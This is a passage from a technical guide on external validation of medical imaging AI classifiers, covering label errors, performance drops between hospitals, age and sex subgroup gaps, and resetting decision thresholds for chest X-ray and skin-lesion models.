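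Between PadChest and the NIH collection, a model trained on one collection's labels could rank the other's images the wrong way round for "infiltration", a vague term for shadows in the lung. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest naming the source of the labels in a model's output, as in "NIH pneumonia", to remind doctors whose definition the model learned.

Rafferty and Rajan later found strong evidence that the software's labels were often wrong. Two radiologists checked 240 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels in each collection. They accepted 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. They accepted at least 75% of the "no finding" labels but only 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and for 64 of these the original report supported the radiologist. The software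 often seems to have misread a sentence that ruled out a disease.

This is consistent with the close agreement between the two programs, since similar programs can make the same mistakes. The radiologists also differed from each other on about a fifth of the images, so not every rejected label is a software error. Rare diseases made up most of the sample, so agreement would be higher on a typical day's X-rays, most of which carry no disease label. Renaming "lung lesion" partly explains the low agreement on lung cancer (15% to 40%).

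Label errors pull a model's measured AUROC towards 0.5. Let A be the AUROC against the truth, a the share of images labelled diseased that really are diseased, and b the share of images labelled healthy that are in fact diseased. If the errors are unrelated to the model's score,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5)

A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.81 at a hospital where a is 0.80 and b is 0.02. At a hospital with better labels, where a is 0.95 and b is 0.01, the same model would score 0.88.

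### Recent chest X-ray tests

Rafferty and Rajan repeated the four-way comparison with seven network designs, using only PA images. They chose thresholds at the source and kept them fixed. The table shows the results for one network, DenseNet161, when moved from PadChest to the NIH collection. F1 measures the overlap between flagged and labelled images.

| | PadChest (source) | NIH |
| --- | --- | --- |
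| AUROC | 0.944 | 0.814 |
| AUPRC | 0.822 | 0.559 |
| F1 | 0.822 | 0.309 |
| Specificity | 0.715 | 0.118 |

AUROC fell much less than AUPRC and F1, a pattern Rafferty and Rajan found across the collections. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold, which was so badly placed for the NIH images that the network flagged almost everything. Both F1 and AUPRC also change with prevalence, so a large drop in either doesn't prove that the network has lost its ability to recognise disease.

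Rafferty and Rajan report that the pair of hospitals mattered more than the network design, which is true of many pairs. For example, networks trained on PadChest scored between 0.806 and 0.830 on NIH images but between 0.533 and 0.646 on CheXpert images. However, networks trained on CheXpert scored between 0.543 and 0.880 on PadChest images, and the closely related ResNet50 and ResNet101 scored 0.590 and 0.880. The team trained each network only once, so it is unclear whether the design or chance caused that gap.

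Rafferty and Rajan's results are much worse than the earlier ones for some pairs. Their seven networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored between 0.498 and 0.582 on CheXpert, which is close to chance, while the network that Pooch and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.763. Rafferty and Rajan reduced the number of images from common classes and had about 29,000 MIMIC-CXR images for training, against about 175,000 in the 2019 study. The choice of training data and other details evidently matter a lot, so a hospital shouldn't take the near-chance scores as typical.

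In the 2026 tuberculosis study, Akhtar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 5,280 images from the TBX11K collection. Averaging the predictions of five training runs gave an AUROC of 0.999 on new images from that collection, but 0.629 on each of two others, from Shenzhen, China, and Montgomery County in the US.

The ResNet-50 had probably learned features peculiar to TBX11K, since harder cases can't easily explain the drop. Half of the patients without tuberculosis in the TBX11K test had other illnesses, while all of those in the two external collections were normal, which should have made the external tests easier. The signs of tuberculosis were also visible in the external images. MedSigLIP, a model that compares images with text and had no training on TBX11K in this study, scored 0.800 on TBX11K, 0.907 on Shenzhen and 0.976 on Montgomery.

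Akhtar and colleagues also looked for duplicates by reducing each image to a 64-bit code and comparing the codes across collections. They removed all 313 images that had a near match in another collection, without checking whether they were true copies, and retrained the network. On the remaining images, the retrained network's AUROC was 0.733 for Shenzhen and 0.678 for Montgomery, compared with 0.633 and 0.627 for the original network. Removing the images helped on average, but two of the five runs got worse at each site, and AUROC remained far below its level on the source data.

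### Skin-lesion tests

Skin-lesion datasets often use different lists of diagnoses. HAM10000 has seven. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* lists nine for the 12,413 public training images from BCN20000, while *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* lists eight because it doesn't list solar lentigo, a harmless brown spot, separately. Both lists include squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that is not a separate class in HAM10000. A model trained on HAM10000 can't give that diagnosis, so its accuracy on the Barcelona images depends on whether the testers drop those cases, merge them with another class or count them as errors.

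Vaussenat and colleagues tested their HAM10000 model on BCN20000 without retraining. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and melanoma sensitivity fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. The fairer starting point for accuracy is 79.5%, from the split by lesion.

Much of the loss in accuracy could come from the mix of diagnoses. Moles, which the model recognised 95.6% of the time at the source, make up 67% of HAM10000 but only 34% of the BCN20000 training images, where 23% are melanomas. If the model had kept its old success rate for each diagnosis, the new mix alone would have lowered its accuracy to between 63% and 71%. The fall in melanoma sensitivity is more worrying because the mix can't explain it. The Barcelona melanomas may be harder to recognise, or the images may differ too much from those in Vienna and Queensland. The model was already weak at the source, where it missed more than half of the melanomas,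 so a better model might lose less.

Bezerra and colleagues trained models on phone photographs from their own hospital (the DermAI set) and tested them on PAD-UFES-20, another Brazilian collection of phone photographs, and vice versa. They also tested both groups of models on DDI, the collection with a balanced range of skin tones. They used only the six diagnoses in PAD-UFES-20 so that the results could be compared. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models.

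| Trained on | Tested on PAD-UFES-20 | Tested on DermAI | Tested on DDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| DermAI | 71.8% | 80.4% | 41.5% |

With six diagnoses, random guessing gives 16.7%, so the models trained on PAD-UFES-20 were useless on DDI. Those trained on DermAI images did almost as well on PAD-UFES-20 as the models trained on that set. Their score of 80.4% on DermAI's own images is less trustworthy. The DermAI set has 3,401 images of only 200 lesions, about 17 each, and Bezerra and colleagues don't say whether they kept images of the same lesion on the same side of the split between training and test images. The set also has only 30 melanoma images, too few for a useful estimate of melanoma sensitivity.

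In the 2018 public competition run by ISIC, the organisation behind the skin image archive, the best algorithms beat the human experts. However, The ASCO Post's *Performance of Machine-Learning Classifiers in the Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* reports that the top three algorithms' lead was significantly smaller on images from sources absent from the training data.

The test was harder in the 2019 contest. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* describes training data that combined HAM10000, BCN20000 and MSK images, and test data with an extra "unknown" class. The best of 64 teams reached a balanced accuracy of 0.636, according to ISIC's leaderboard.

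In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Rotemberg and colleagues (2022) found that the 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of the images of these unfamiliar diseases as malignant, which they point out would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. An external test that includes only the diagnoses on the model's list would miss this problem, so a clinic should keep every lesion in its sample, including those with diagnoses not on the list.

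### Why a score can rise at a new hospital

Models sometimes score higher at the target than at the source. In the 2019 comparison, the network trained on CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.804 on CheXpert and 0.816 on PadChest. The ResNet101 that Rafferty and Rajan trained on CheXpert went from 0.816 to 0.880. The PadChest test was probably easier, so these higher scores don't show that the networks work better in Spain. Networks trained on PadChest scored higher still on its images, and the ResNet101 among them reached 0.943.

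Cleaner labels are one possible reason, as the formula for label errors shows. Another is the use of healthy people as the comparison group. Akhtar and colleagues compared the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays with 800 from healthy people and with 800 from people with other illnesses. MedSigLIP's AUROC was 0.953 in the first comparison and 0.647 in the second. On a Vietnamese collection, its AUROC was 0.918 for distinguishing tuberculosis X-rays from those with no finding and 0.331 for distinguishing them from pneumonia X-rays, so it usually gave the pneumonia patients the higher tuberculosis score. A hospital that tests such a model only on healthy volunteers and confirmed cases will get a high AUROC but learn little about how the model performs on patients who arrive with a cough.

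Higher prevalence can also raise some performance measures. For consolidation, the CheXpert models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an MCC of 0.336 on images from their original hospital and 0.551 on the NIH images. The radiologists' MCC also rose, from 0.359 to 0.455. A model with a fixed sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 has an MCC of 0.45 when 5% of patients have the disease and 0.62 when 15% do. The team had enriched the NIH sample with diseased cases, so higher prevalence may explain some of the rise.

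### From one hospital to the next

A good external test result shows how a classifier performs at the hospital that supplied the images, but the same classifier may perform much worse at another. The ResNet50 that Rafferty and Rajan trained on NIH images scored 0.914 on those images, 0.882 on PadChest and 0.538 on CheXpert. A developer who had tested it only on NIH and PadChest images would have reported that it transfers well.

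Testing at more hospitals helps, though more slowly than one might expect. Suppose a share f of all hospitals would get unacceptable results from a model. The chance that it passes at k randomly chosen hospitals is (1 − f)ᵏ. The largest f that would still give k passes in a row at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If a model passes at every hospital in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 0.95 for a sample of one, 0.53 for four and 0.26 for ten. A model that passes at four hospitals could therefore still fail at about half of the others. The real uncertainty may be larger, because developers usually test at hospitals they already work with, not at random ones.

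Few cleared products have even that much public evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1995 and 2023, about three quarters of them for radiology. Testing sites were reported for only 127 devices (18.4%), with a median of four sites per device. Some of the others may have been tested at several sites that went unreported.

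Fewer than half of the devices had a reported sample size, and the median was 300. A sample of 300 includes 139 diseased patients only if almost half have the disease. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* tested whether language models could extract the number of test sites from FDA summaries. An earlier manual review of 130 devices included so few multi-site studies that the researchers had to add 78 more devices to the test.

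Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI for heart scans, points out that this clearance doesn't certify a clinical benefit. Of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025, three had been tested on patient outcomes, according to a 2026 census (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

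Reporting guidelines should make published studies easier to judge. TRIPOD+AI applies to prediction models, STARD-AI to studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM to AI in medical imaging. Together, they call for researchers to report confidence intervals and explain how they selected patients, established the reference diagnoses, chose the threshold and sample size, and separated training data from test data. TRIPOD+AI also calls for a description of how the evaluation data differ from the development data, which is the information a target hospital needs most.

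The guidelines are voluntary, however, and average compliance with CLAIM was 63% in the heart-scan review. The guidelines also cover what researchers report, not how well they design the study, so a paper can follow every item and still describe a test on 40 diseased patients from one hospital. A hospital can use the guidelines as a list of questions for the developer, but it still needs to test the classifier on its own patients and repeat the test when its machines, patients or software change.

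## Checking results by age and sex

An external test usually produces one sensitivity and one specificity, each averaged over patients of every age and both sexes. Either figure can fall at a new hospital because the hospital sees more of the patients whom the model already diagnosed poorly at the source, or because the model performs worse on the same kind of patient. The first loss is predictable from the patients' ages and sexes. The second suggests a difference in imaging machines, labels or disease severity that needs investigating.

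### Splitting a drop into two parts

The numbers in this example are invented. A model moves to a hospital with older patients, and its sensitivity falls from 0.855 to 0.759.

| | Share of diseased patients, source | Sensitivity, source | Share of diseased patients, target | Sensitivity, target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 60 | 70% | 0.90 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 60 and over | 30% | 0.75 | 70% | 0.72 |
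| All | 100% | 0.855 | 100% | 0.759 |

To separate the two causes, combine the target's patients with the source's sensitivities: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.795. This is the sensitivity the target would see if the model had lost nothing within either age group. The patient mix therefore accounts for 0.855 − 0.795 = 0.060 of the drop, and loss within the groups for the other 0.036. In general, if w and s are a group's share of the diseased patients and its sensitivity at the source, and w′ and s′ are the same at the target,

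drop = Σ (w − w′) s + Σ w′ (s − s′)

where the sums run over the groups. A hospital can work out the first term before it runs the model, provided that the developer has published sensitivity by age and the hospital knows the ages of its own diseased patients.

The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. Applying the target's sensitivities to the source's patient mix first gives 0.811, which attributes 0.044 to loss within groups and 0.052 to the change in mix. The order above suits a hospital better because it weights the losses by the hospital's own patients.

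The second term is also much less certain than it looks. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.90 with a margin of error of 0.05 takes 139 diseased patients. If the target's test had that many, about 42 would be under 60 and 97 would be older. The margins of error for the two groups would be about 0.11 and 0.09, so losses of 0.05 and 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

The same calculation works for specificity, using each group's share of the healthy patients instead of the diseased ones. It doesn't work for AUROC, which also compares diseased patients in one group with healthy patients in another. Broad groups can hide differences in age. If the target's "60 and over" patients are mostly in their eighties and the source's are mostly in their sixties, part of the loss within that group comes from that difference.

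### Who gets a false all-clear

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a finding whom a network labelled "no finding". They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH collection separately, and on all three pooled (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). The table shows the groups with the highest rates.

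| Data | Sex | Age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Women | 20–40 |
| NIH | Men | Over 80 |
| All three pooled | Women | 0–20 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the rates were also higher for Black and Hispanic patients and for those on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The NIH result differs from the others. Its figure for patients over 80 came from only 37 test images, the NIH hospital admits patients selected for research, and the dataset's "no finding" label covers a different list of diseases.

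The groups with more false all-clears had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have raised both, so the networks must be skewed towards "healthy" for these patients. That is convincing, but the skew could arise simply because younger patients are healthier on average and a model that recognises age will give them lower disease scores.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 younger patients and 80 of 100 older patients are ill. The model clears 12 ill patients in each group, along with 48 healthy younger patients and 12 healthy older ones. It therefore misses 30% of the ill younger patients and 15% of the ill older ones. But its all-clear is wrong for 12 of 60 younger patients (20%) and 12 of 24 older ones (50%). The younger group does worse on the first measure and better on the second. The same reversal appeared in the real data, where women and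 younger people were less likely to be ill after an all-clear.

If the model decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, the share of ill patients it misses in each group seems the more important figure, because those patients will wait longer. A doctor interpreting a single all-clear needs to know how often all-clears are wrong in that patient's group.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared such gaps in CheXzero with those of radiologists. CheXzero is a foundation model, a large network trained for general use and then applied to particular tasks. It learned from X-rays paired with text, without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images it was about as accurate as three radiologists at recognising fluid around the lungs and two other findings, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between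 the sexes and between age groups than theirs did. On PadChest, the gap between the sexes exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of them.

The age gaps are too widespread to be chance. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, is less certain. The reported 95% interval is 22.5 to 26.0, but only 102 images had this finding. If half came from women, the margin of error on the gap should be nearly 20 points either way.

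### Does unequal training data cause the gap between the sexes?

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues tested whether models do worse on one sex because they saw fewer images of it in training. They trained networks on NIH images with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, keeping the size of the training set and the number of cases of each disease the same, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even at a ratio of 25 to 75, the average AUROC for the minority sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. A balanced set was about as good for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex. The team saw the same pattern in CheXpert and with two other network designs.

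The design isolates the sex ratio well, but it shows only that an unbalanced training set can produce a gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) looked for other causes in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. Some patients in the NIH collection have as many as 184 images, so the team used one image per patient, choosing one that showed disease where possible. They trained networks on 0%, 50% or 100% women. For a collapsed lung, the networks did better on NIH men than on NIH women even after training only on women, but on CheXpert the pattern reversed.

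One suggested cause was that breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, a problem for radiologists too. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also trained networks on each image collection and tested them on the other. The large gap for collapsed lung appeared whenever the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection the network had trained on. The cause therefore lies largely in the NIH test images or their labels. The cropping experiment is weaker evidence because it also removed part of the lungs and slightly lowered the scores for both sexes.

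Chest drains are one possible explanation for a sex gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks tested on either collection missed more collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. If fewer women than men in the NIH test set had drains, the networks would miss more women even if sex itself did not affect their predictions. A hospital that finds a sex gap for collapsed lung should compare men with women separately among patients with and without drains.

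Foundation models still have this problem. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) describes an experiment similar to the one from 2020. Researchers trained the last part of several such models on CheXpert images of men, women or both, then tested them on each sex. Training on both usually gave better scores, but most of the models still performed unequally for some groups. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) reports that one version of MedCLIP had an F1 of 71.1% for young men, 52.0% for young women and 57.4% for old men. F1 rises when a disease is more common, so part of that difference may reflect prevalence. Further training on labelled images widened the gaps for most of the models tested.

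*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) kept the foundation model, Rad-DINO, fixed and varied the part that turns its features into diagnoses. For pneumonia on MIMIC-CXR, a simple final layer gave an AUROC of 0.791, and a much larger component that also used Rad-DINO's earlier layers gave 0.855. The larger component was best for all eight findings. It narrowed the gaps between groups for some findings and widened them for others, so a hospital can't assume that a more accurate version performs more evenly across groups.

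### Corrections that do not carry over

The most extensive study of this problem is *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They then tested the networks on five other chest X-ray collections (CheXpert, NIH, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM-ACR).

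With ordinary training, the share of sick patients that a network missed differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two kinds of correction helped on new MIMIC-CXR images. One gives more weight to groups that are rare or badly served. The other is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict age or sex from the first network's features, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. For an enlarged heart, each could close a 20-point age gap with little change in AUROC.

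The closed gaps often reopened at other hospitals. Networks with high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR usually had high AUROC elsewhere too, but their gaps did not transfer as predictably. The team compared each network's gap on the source data with its gap on the other collections for 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest networks on the source data were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were positive but below 0.5, so in half of the cases a small gap on the source data was a poor or misleading guide to the gap elsewhere.

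A shift can harm one group more than another. The gap between two groups at the target equals their gap at the source plus the change for one group minus the change for the other. For a network trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding, the underdiagnosis rates for men and women differed by only 0.1 points on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A developer's certificate of equal performance on CheXpert would have been accurate, but it would not have revealed the gap in Boston, where the MIMIC-CXR images were taken.

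Yang and colleagues also found that networks whose features contained less information about age, sex and race tended to have smaller gaps at new hospitals. Choosing a network on that basis worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. But they set a separate threshold for each dataset, so gaps may be larger at a hospital that keeps the developer's threshold.

Gupta and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Sex could be predicted from Rad-DINO's features with an AUROC of 0.997, and the version whose features revealed the least about race had some of the largest gaps. The two results may be compatible, because Yang's team measured missed patients at a threshold, while Gupta's team measured AUROC within each group. A network that lowers the scores of all young patients will miss more of them at a common threshold, yet it may rank them as well as before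 and show no gap in AUROC. The 2026 study also used only one collection, so it did not test transfer between hospitals. Whether or not the results are compatible, a hospital has to test for gaps directly.

### Moving to a hospital with very different patients

*Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* gives a real example of a large change in patients. In the source data, MIMIC-CXR, 52% of patients are men and most are inpatients. The target data has 259,361 X-rays of US veterans treated as outpatients in Boston, 93% of whom are men. Patients over 60 account for 77% of the veterans' examinations, against 59% in MIMIC-CXR.

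A network trained on MIMIC-CXR transferred fairly well. Its AUROC was significantly lower than on held-out MIMIC-CXR images for only two of 14 labels. It fell from 0.727 to 0.519 for a widened outline of the heart and central chest, and from 0.876 to 0.793 for medical devices such as tubes. But the held-out images came from only 293 patients, so other losses would have been hard to confirm. The fall from 0.714 to 0.619 for fractures, for example, was not statistically significant.

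The researchers compared performance by age, sex and year of examination, and it varied most by year. This is plausible because machines, software and the style of reports all change over a decade. It doesn't prove that age and sex matter less, because results spread out more when there are more groups, and the X-rays span 13 calendar years but only six age bands and two sexes. Labels could also contribute. When two programs extracted labels from the same veterans' reports, the network's AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.753 with one set of labels and 0.862 with the other, a larger difference than the change of hospital made.

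At a hospital where 93% of the patients with a disease are men, a model's overall sensitivity is almost no guide to its sensitivity for women. If its sensitivity were 0.85 for men and 0.65 for women (invented figures), the overall figure would be 0.836.

Few researchers have varied patients' ages deliberately. Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues did so with two datasets in *Unraveling the Effects of Age-Based Distribution Shifts on Medical Image Classifiers*, and found that the loss depended on both the patients' ages and the balance between diagnoses. Testing age alone can therefore mislead, since diseases change with age. The move from adults to children is an extreme case. In *From Adults to Children* (2026), the adult and child X-ray collections shared only five labels.

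### Sex in skin-lesion classifiers

Much less work exists on sex differences in skin-lesion diagnosis, and the results conflict. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2025) cites an early model for the 2017 ISIC images with an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.77 for women. It also cites a 2022 study by Sies and colleagues, which found no significant difference between the sexes in a commercial classifier, even though most of the training images came from men. Yang and colleagues' 2023 study found gaps by sex and by age below 2 percentage points in a side test on 32,259 ISIC images.

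Pedersen and colleagues trained a standard network on phone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100%. The sex ratio had no significant effect. Averaged across all ratios, the network's AUROC was 0.758 for men and 0.716 for women. A simple model that used measurements such as asymmetry and colour scored 0.727 for men and 0.745 for women, which was not a significant difference.

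The team reports a statistically significant gap between the network's results for men and women (p = 0.007). But the 50 training runs behind that p-value reused two test sets, each with 52 men and 52 women. If those men happened to have clearer lesions, every run would show the same advantage for men, so the p-value makes the gap look more certain than it is.

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) ran the closest counterpart to the 2020 X-ray experiment in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They kept one lesion per patient from the ISIC archive and built training sets with seven sex ratios, equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, and the same balance of ages. Networks trained mostly on men did better on men, while those trained on balanced data or mostly on women did about equally well on both sexes. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, results for each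 sex were worse when it was in the minority.

Raumanns and colleagues then tested the networks on PAD-UFES-20 and on DERM7PT, a set of 1,011 dermoscopic cases from Italy. AUROC fell on both, and the difference between men and women was smaller than on the ISIC images. The sex gap on the source data again did not predict the gap elsewhere. They suggest that the commercial classifier showed no gap because it was trained on more than 150,000 images, but nobody has tested this by varying the amount of training data. They ran each ratio with five random seeds and did no significance tests. In a parallel experiment with three age mixes, older patients had lower scores in all three.

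This evidence suggests that a skin classifier could perform much better for one sex than the other, but probably won't. Clinics should still check, comparing lesions on the same part of the body, because men and women tend to get melanomas in different places.

### Small groups and misleading gaps

Checking results by group takes far more patients than checking them overall. If 30% of the diseased patients are under 60 and half of those are women, women under 60 make up 15% of the diseased patients. A test that includes 139 of them needs about 930 diseased patients in total, or about 9,300 consecutive images at a prevalence of 10%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 members or fewer, but even a group of 16 gives a margin of error of about 0.20 around a sensitivity of 0.80. Few hospitals have enough patients to test combinations of age, sex and race, so most should choose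 in advance one or two groups for which a missed diagnosis would matter most.

Choosing the comparisons in advance also limits false discoveries. A hospital that checks 14 findings for a sex gap and an age gap makes 28 comparisons. If no real gaps exist and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Pedersen and colleagues ran eight tests of the sex ratio, so they required p < 0.006. With 28 comparisons the limit is 0.0018, which a real but moderate gap in a small group will rarely meet. A hospital can treat a gap that does not meet the limit as a reason to collect more cases from that group.

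Finally, a gap can close because results got worse for the better-off group. Suppose a model finds 90% of diseased men and 80% of diseased women, and after a correction it finds 78% of each. The gap is gone, but the model now misses more diseased people of both sexes. Similarly, when a hospital compares products, one with no significant gap may perform worse overall. In the 2025 foundation-model experiment, DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, showed no significant gap between any groups but had the lowest median score.

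Corrections can have other drawbacks. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that equalising both false alarms and false all-clears across groups may require deliberately making a model worse for one group, and they doubt that this is ethical. Among the 3,456 networks, those with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration. A hospital should therefore compare each group's sensitivity and specificity before and after a correction, and accept it only if the worse-off group has gained.

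## Resetting the decision threshold

A classifier can rank patients at the target hospital almost as well as it did at the source hospital and still make far worse decisions about them. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while sensitivity and specificity depend on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. A hospital can correct a misplaced threshold without retraining the model, but resetting the threshold can't improve a poor ranking, so the hospital needs to know which problem it has.

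### Why ranking can survive when decisions fail

A network computes its score s by applying the sigmoid function to the log odds, log(s/(1 − s)), so a score of 0.50 has log odds of 0. In an invented example, the log odds at the source hospital follow a bell curve centred on −1 for healthy patients and another centred on +1 for diseased patients, both with a standard deviation of 1. At the target hospital, a different machine lowers every patient's log odds by 1.

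| | Source, threshold 0.50 | Target, threshold 0.50 | Target, threshold 0.27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

With the old threshold, the model misses half of the diseased patients at the target hospital, compared with 16% at the source hospital. Lowering the threshold to 0.27, which has log odds of −1, restores the original results.

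If a misplaced threshold is the only problem, sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. If both have fallen, the model separates diseased from healthy patients less well than before, and no new threshold can restore both.

This check helps interpret a recent study from Thailand. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) trained a chest X-ray model at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok and tested it on 5,992 cases from 13 Thai hospitals. Mean AUROC over nine findings fell only from 0.994 to 0.970, but mean sensitivity fell from 92.4% to 82.2%. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), sensitivity fell from 91.1% to 66.9%, while AUROC was still 0.983. The team attributes these losses to the fixed threshold. But mean specificity also fell, from 98.6% to 95.9%, so the threshold can be only part of the explanation. A lower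 threshold would catch some of the missed cases but cause more false alarms. The atelectasis sensitivity at the 13 hospitals is also uncertain by about 8 points either way, because they had only 118 cases of it.

### From the NIH to Stanford and Hanoi

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, give a more extreme example. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbouring areas of the image, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into tiles and compares them all with one another. For each finding, the team chose the threshold with the highest F1 on NIH validation images and kept it fixed while testing both networks on 21,834 NIH images, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from the two Hanoi hospitals. Panels of radiologists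 had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images.

Both models still ranked images well on the new data. On the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford labels share, average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 for DenseNet-121 and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the transformer. On ten findings shared with Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 for DenseNet-121 and from 0.817 to 0.886 for the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues think the rise reflects cleaner labels in Hanoi. Sensitivity at the NIH thresholds changed much more than AUROC, and it did not always fall.

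| Finding and network | NIH | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.424 | 0.008 |
| Enlarged heart, DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.409 | 0.136 |
| Atelectasis, ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.495 | 0.700 |
| Fibrosis (scarred lung tissue), ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.202 | 0.447 |

DenseNet-121 detected oedema in one of the 121 Stanford patients who had it, a sensitivity of 0.008, and the transformer detected it in none. Yet DenseNet-121 ranked the Stanford images for oedema with an AUROC of 0.83.

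Prevalence can't explain this loss. Oedema was much more common in the Stanford images (16.8%) than in the NIH test images (2.2%), but a pure prevalence shift would have left sensitivity at 0.424. Either the images of oedema must look different, or the label must mean different things at the two hospitals. Projection may be one cause, since 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view were AP, against 38% at the NIH, and separate thresholds for each view might have helped. The labels may be another cause, because the NIH labels came from text mining. The study wasn't designed to separate these causes.

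Losses are often smaller than this. Akhtar and colleagues chose, for each of four models, the threshold that caught 95% of the tuberculosis cases in the TBX11K training images, then applied it unchanged to four other sets of images. It still caught at least 95% in only four of the 16 tests, but in the other 12 it caught between 85.4% and 94.0%, which a hospital might accept. Some of the tests that met the target had worse results overall because the models flagged too many people without tuberculosis. In two of them, OpenCLIP, a general-purpose model, reached 95% by calling nearly everyone positive (specificity was 0.043 and 0.026). In VinDr-CXR, CheXficient caught 97.6% of the tuberculosis cases but also flagged 209 of 210 pneumonia patients.

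Three of the 12 failures were on new images from TBX11K itself. A threshold set to catch exactly 95% of cases in one sample will fall short in about half of new samples from the same source, by chance alone. A hospital that needs to catch 95% should therefore set the threshold to catch more than that in the sample.

### Heatmaps and the distance from the threshold

Some developers show a saliency map beside each result, hoping that doctors will notice when the model has responded to the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps help find wrong decisions. For each decision, they calculated the share of the map's highlighting that fell on the chest and divided it by the share of the image that the chest occupied. Highlighting spread evenly over the image would give a value of 1.

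They compared this measure with the model's own confidence, for which they used the margin:

margin = log odds of the score − log odds of the threshold

A score just above the threshold has a margin near 0. The team fitted a model to detect wrong decisions on half of the NIH test patients, using the size of the margin and the difference between the scores for an image and its mirror image. They then added the saliency measure and compared the model with and without it by AUROC, which here is the probability that a correct decision gets a higher confidence value than a wrong one.

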